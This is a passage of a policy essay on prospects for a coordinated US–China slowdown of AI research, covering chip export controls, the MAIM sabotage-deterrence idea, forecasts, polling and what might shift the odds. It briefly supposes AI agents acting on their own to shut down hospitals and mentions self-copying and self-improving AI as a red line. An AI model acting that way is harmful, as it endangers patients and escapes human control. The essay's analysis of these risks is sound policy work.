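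At the same time, the government wants more AI in science. The State Council's August 2025 *关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (roughly, "Opinions on carrying out the 'AI Plus' initiative") puts science first among the areas AI should transform and calls for faster discovery. In this respect, Beijing's policy looks much like Washington's Genesis Mission. Officials in either capital who argued for a slowdown would be opposing their own government's research plans.

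Some of China's best-known computer scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, met Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in Beijing. Their joint statement, which Chinese media call *北京AI安全国际共识* (roughly, "Beijing international consensus on AI safety"), listed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This limit on recursive self-improvement predates *Pacing the Frontier* by more than two years.

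Chinese businesspeople have been less receptive to slowing down. When Western researchers called for a six-month pause in 2023, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, replied that "不发展才是最大的不安全", meaning that failing to develop is the greatest danger. Zhou was thinking of China's position behind the leaders in AI, where a pause would have kept it.

None of this shows whether China would accept a joint slowdown. The scientists in the Beijing group advise the government but don't speak for it, and neither does Zhou, who sells software. Official documents would allow an agreement on human control, but they don't offer to wait. Bessent's claim that the Chinese "won't pause" is a guess, and nobody has tested it by publicly making a concrete proposal.

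### Chips as leverage

Export controls are the strongest tool the United States has used on Chinese AI. Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The restrictions have left Chinese developers short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese publication 暗涌 (Waves) in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

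Washington could offer to relax the controls if China accepted limits on AI research and let inspectors check compliance. The controls also give more warning time, since in Gan's model a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up in secret.

These two uses of the controls conflict. The controls give the United States leverage only if it is willing to sell chips, but each chip sold shortens the warning it would have if China cheated. It would do better to reward China for an agreement with chips in data centres open to inspection, which would also make compliance easier to check.

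Trump has so far sold access to chips for money instead. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Such a deal gives up some US leverage without getting any restraint on AI research in return.

The controls also damage trust. Three weeks before they began, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Chinese officials reasonably concluded that the aim was to hold their country back, and may suspect the same aim behind an American proposal to slow AI. In its 2023 *全球人工智能治理倡议* (roughly, "Global AI governance initiative"), China objects to countries using technological monopolies to cut others off from the AI supply chain.

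In July 2025, while American lawmakers were proposing that exported chips should report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door. Nvidia said it did not. Any agreement that relied on monitoring devices inside American chips would raise the same suspicion, so China would probably insist on examining the devices or building its own.

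Americans also have reasons for distrust. In December 2026, committees in both chambers of Congress questioned Huang about Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed. He said he had not known of any diversion. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas next year. Given this scrutiny, a president who offered China more chips as part of a safety deal would have trouble explaining it to either party.

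China can apply pressure too. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers of chips, motors and weapons need. It suspended most of them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea a few weeks later. The episode shows that the two governments can quickly agree to ease restrictions on each other when both are losing money. But compliance with a limit on research would be much harder to check than shipments of metals, which both governments could confirm within weeks.

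### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes what might restrain the two countries if they never agree. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and later moved to Meta. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to sabotage a country that comes close to building superintelligence. The rivals would begin with spying and covert interference, and would openly attack data centres if nothing else worked.

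Governments have little to gain from bidding for dominance in AI if they all expect any such bid to be sabotaged. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". They think it largely describes the world already, because data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They want governments to make this deterrence more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack, keeping data centres away from cities and sharing enough information to avoid mistakes.

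MAIM's one great advantage over a treaty as a way to slow AI research is that it requires no trust. A government that can wreck its rival's project does not have to believe its rival's promises.

The main criticism of MAIM, made by Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a government would not know when to act. Nuclear deterrence only requires a country to survive an unmistakable attack and strike back, whereas MAIM requires it to act before the danger arrives, based on what its spies can learn about a rival's research. It might miss a better algorithm that needed no new buildings, or mistake an ordinary training run for a final push to superintelligence and attack without cause.

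Automating AI research makes this harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats fully automated AI research as one of the most dangerous things a rival could attempt. But companies now do their automated research in the same data centres that serve their customers, and the change from mostly to fully automated research might show only in their internal records. By then, other governments might have only weeks to respond.

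Carrying out the threat could also start a war between countries with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone would take that risk over a data centre, and if leaders doubt it too, the threat won't deter them. Smaller acts of sabotage are more believable threats, but they may not achieve much. The Stuxnet computer worm, which analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

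Better security would weaken the deterrent as well. Amodei and many others have good reasons, including the risk of theft, to want American companies to protect their models and data centres against foreign spies. Under MAIM, each improvement would make a rival less sure that it could stop an American project in time, and so more tempted to act early or to race. To rely on this kind of deterrence, a government would have to leave its most valuable research partly exposed, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing choosing to do that.

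## How likely is a coordinated slowdown?

A coordinated slowdown could be three companies each waiting a fortnight before using a new model, or a treaty that stops AI research everywhere. The chances are so different that it helps to take four outcomes separately:

1. several frontier companies adopt waiting periods before using new models for AI research
2. one major country makes a speed limit binding by law
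3. the United States and China both slow down, and each can check on the other
4. every country halts, with no date or condition for restarting.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters used to think it very unlikely that even one company would pause training. In *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), 85 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 2.5% chance that one of these labs would pause all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. None did so in time, but within a year of the deadline OpenAI had interrupted its training twice and Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next models. Although the forecast was reasonable at the time, a summer of incidents made it out of date.

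There is now roughly an even chance that at least three frontier companies will have some kind of waiting period by the end of 2027. Anthropic already has one, the heads of several rivals have endorsed pacing, and companies that act separately run little risk of an antitrust case. But Google was advertising its models' self-improvement in November. Any new waiting periods will probably be about as short as Anthropic's 14 days, which rivals could easily copy.

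There is no good forecast for a binding speed limit, so an estimate has to start from the steps a law would need. If there is a 40% chance that Congress passes a speed limit by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance that the president then signs it or Congress overrides his veto, the chance that it becomes law is 16%. If the law only allows officials to set a limit, as the SAFE AI Act would, and there is an even chance that they use that power, the chance of a binding limit falls to 8%. These inputs are guesses, but even at 70% for each step, the chance is only 49% with two steps and 34% with three.

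Timing lowers the odds further. Congress would have to pass a law by mid-2027 for it to bind anyone before 2029, if the law had an 18-month delay before taking effect, like the SAFE AI Act's. China could act faster because its officials don't need a statute, but a country trying to catch up has less reason to slow down alone.

Metaculus has asked twice, in almost the same words, about a treaty between the United States and China. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* and *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* both count any treaty that controls or monitors the development of AI. The forecasts in the table date from before 2026.

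| Question | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will both countries be party to such a treaty? | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Will both countries have signed one? | 35% | 58% | 70% |

Signing a treaty is easier than joining it. The United States, for example, signed the 1996 ban on nuclear tests but has never ratified it. This difference might explain some of the gap, but a gap of 33 percentage points in 2040 is large enough to suggest that neither set of numbers deserves much confidence. Both sets are also too high as estimates of the chance of a slowdown, because a treaty that only let inspectors count chips would qualify.

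Other forecasts come from very few people. On one question, 11 Metaculus forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and there was no treaty by the question's deadline. In 2023, Metaculus held a workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. About 20 people took part, with five or six answering each question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the results as authoritative.

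The forecast that most closely matches a verified slowdown comes from *AI 2040*, which proposes one. It gives a 5–20% chance to "Plan A (or something like it)", according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a late-July interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. People who have spent months on a plan may overrate its prospects, though Kokotajlo is hardly an optimist, since he does not expect anyone to solve the main safety problems in time. The interview also came before the September endorsements, the White House accord and the November summit, which made cooperation somewhat easier to imagine but produced no limit on pace.

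The lower end of that range looks about right for a deal by 2030. A deal might also come too late, because Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and about half the probability in each Metaculus forecast for 2040 falls after 2030.

These outcomes also affect one another. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress comes largely from copying American progress, so an American speed limit would slow both countries. If he is right, a domestic law would raise the chance of a deal with Beijing, and the United States would lose less of its lead than if China kept its current pace.

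A worldwide halt is far less likely than the rest, perhaps 1% by 2030. It would need everything a US–China deal needs, plus the consent or coercion of every other country able to build advanced AI. Hardly anyone is asking for it, and even the strictest public proposals set conditions for starting again.

### What earlier appeals achieved

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. According to Metaculus, the letter collected more than 25,000 signatures in five weeks. No major lab paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI a few months later.

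For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 experts who were early signatories of the open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and 37 replied. Almost none had much hope that companies would pause, and several thought it was the wrong request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents wanted to alert the public, push regulators to act and give companies an excuse to be careful. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who refused to sign, but it shows that a long list of signatures doesn't necessarily mean the signatories expect a pause.

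The letter did better on these more modest aims. Within weeks, senior White House officials met the heads of AI companies to discuss the risks, and by November the American and Chinese governments had both signed the Bletchley Declaration. How much the letter contributed is unclear, because ChatGPT was also forcing politicians to pay attention to AI at the time.

The October 2025 statement went further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in the world. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, complained that the statement did not explain how a ban would work. Scott Alexander replied that agreeing on a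 goal gets people to work out the details.

Some details did follow. MIRI published its draft treaty a month after the statement, though it must have started writing earlier, and Alexander himself helped write *AI 2040*. But no government has adopted the prohibition, and the companies that now talk about pacing reject a general pause.

The employees' letter of July 2026 asked for much less than either appeal, and companies began to slow some of their work within weeks. But OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face attack, not to the letter, so the slowdown isn't evidence that modest requests work better than bold ones.

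### What voters want, and how much they care

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave 1,202 adults four options for the pace at which companies should develop AI (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Thirty per cent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. In the same week, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a milder question about whether AI was developing too quickly or too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent said too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly.

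There is little evidence for the usual objection that people would change their minds if they thought about China, though they might. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 survey in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, but *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) notes that it is unclear how they would rank that against safety. Competing with China had less support in the AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Slightly under half thought it should be a high priority, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

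Support drops when the proposal is a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. Given a choice between two policies, they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. Voters therefore seem closer to Amodei's position than to MIRI's. The public would also accept strong government powers. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in July, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky AI system.

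However, few people vote based on AI. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that 16% of Americans in September named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% the previous December. By comparison, 60% named the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 38% healthcare. The share for AI is higher when a question lets people name many issues. In *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026), 35% of 1,119 adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy.

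On election day, about four in ten voters said the economy was the most important issue, and three in ten said the state of democracy was, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI. The poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in the spring named AI or data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in November. A member of Congress who ignores a popular but low-priority cause usually faces no consequences, but AI companies and their investors will certainly notice a vote to slow them down.

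Distrust is another obstacle. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in Verasight's survey 43% thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies. Voters who want a slowdown may therefore oppose one that Amodei and Altman helped to design.

### What could change the odds

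A serious accident is the event most likely to change minds quickly. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists the Hugging Face attack first among the reasons AI safety entered public debate in September. The others were an Anthropic report on users who had sought help with research relevant to biological weapons, and people's growing experience of AI in their own lives.

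The attack seems to have drawn attention to AI more than it changed opinions. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good, little different from March. But over roughly the same period, AI rose as a political priority, and executives who had been racing began to talk about restraint. Another accident might likewise make leaders act on a worry that most of the public already has.

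The response would depend on the kind of accident. If a swarm of agents shut down hospitals on its own, a limit on AI research would be an obvious response. If terrorists used a chatbot to make a pathogen, governments would more likely restrict who could use the best models, and companies could keep using them for research. People already worry more about the second kind of accident. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting alone, by 52% to 33%.

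An accident can also lead to secrecy. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to say as little as possible, and a government that thinks a rival could exploit the failure might classify the details or move the work into a military laboratory. Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company to hide an accident, but they would have no access to a secret government project. Phillip Isola of MIT told Struckman and Kupiec in 2023 that many people think it takes a first catastrophe to get regulation. Benjamin Rosman, another signatory of the letter, worried that with AI there might be only one chance to get something right.

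Job losses would lead many more people to support a slowdown. In March, seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, according to an earlier edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 41% of those with jobs were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. If unemployment rose sharply, a party that promised to slow AI could win votes from people who have never heard of recursive self-improvement.

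But those voters would want protection from AI at work, which wouldn't require slowing AI research. Congress could tax companies that replace staff, or require a human driver in every truck, without affecting experiments at OpenAI. A recession would also make governments keener on any industry still investing, and they would need tax revenue to support the unemployed.

The new Congress could also help or hurt. Democrats will control it from January, and their voters are more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI. Even if no bill becomes law, committee chairs can call executives to testify and demand documents. But if slowing AI becomes a Democratic cause, its supporters could lose Republican votes and Trump's signature, even though more than half of Republicans now think AI is moving too fast. Congress will also have other business. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs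 and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about eight in ten registered voters want lowering the cost of living to be among its highest priorities, and about seven in ten say the same of ending the war with Iran.

A fall in AI investment would make a slowdown easier to agree to, because companies would have less growth to give up and less money to lobby against it. Weaker companies might merge or close, leaving fewer parties to an agreement. But a company at risk of failing may cut its safety staff first and release products before they are ready. It would also still own its chips, so if customers used fewer of them, it could give more to its researchers, and AI research might speed up while the business shrank. Politicians might also take the fall in investment as a sign that the danger had passed.

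The effect of China narrowing its gap with the United States is the hardest to predict. If China caught up, it would have less reason to see a joint slowdown as a trick to keep it behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched rivals keep to a pause more readily than a follower does. A narrower gap would also leave Washington with less of a lead to protect.

But in a close race, American companies could no longer pause for even a few months on their own without risking their lead, and in most published race models, rivals cut back on safety when they learn that they are nearly tied. The argument that slowing America slows China would also be weaker if China had closed the gap through its own research. A smaller gap therefore probably makes unilateral restraint less likely. It probably also makes a negotiated deal more likely, but only if the two governments start talking before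 either thinks it can win.

### A slowdown that nobody agreed to

AI research could also slow because companies run short of electricity, chips or money. The most likely political cause is opposition to data centres. Boudreau found that 58% of Americans would oppose one in their community, up from 32% in December, and Quinnipiac put the figure at 72%. CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that large majorities of voters told exit pollsters in November that they would oppose one too.

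Most of these voters are not trying to slow AI research. In Boudreau's survey, their main worries were higher electricity bills and scarce water. A company that built its own power station and paid for the town's water supply could win many of them over, and then build as much as it liked. Local opposition also affects only countries where residents can block construction, so a data centre that voters block in Ohio could still go up in Inner Mongolia.

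A compute shortage may slow research less than it seems to. In the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic, halving the compute available for experiments reduces software progress by about 27%. If better AI then increased research labour by 76%, progress would return to its original rate. Companies can also protect their research by first cutting the compute that serves customers. A shortage also gives them more reason to look for algorithms that need fewer chips, which is the hardest kind of work to monitor.

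A shortage of chips can slow a company that is exercising no restraint. If that company were given twice as many chips tomorrow, it would speed up at once, perhaps abruptly if it had a backlog of ideas it lacked the chips to test, whereas a company under a binding speed limit would still have to wait. Similarly, a company that lacks the electricity for its next training run loses nothing by announcing that it will delay the run for safety, so its rivals would be foolish to treat the announcement as proof that it would still wait once it had the electricity.
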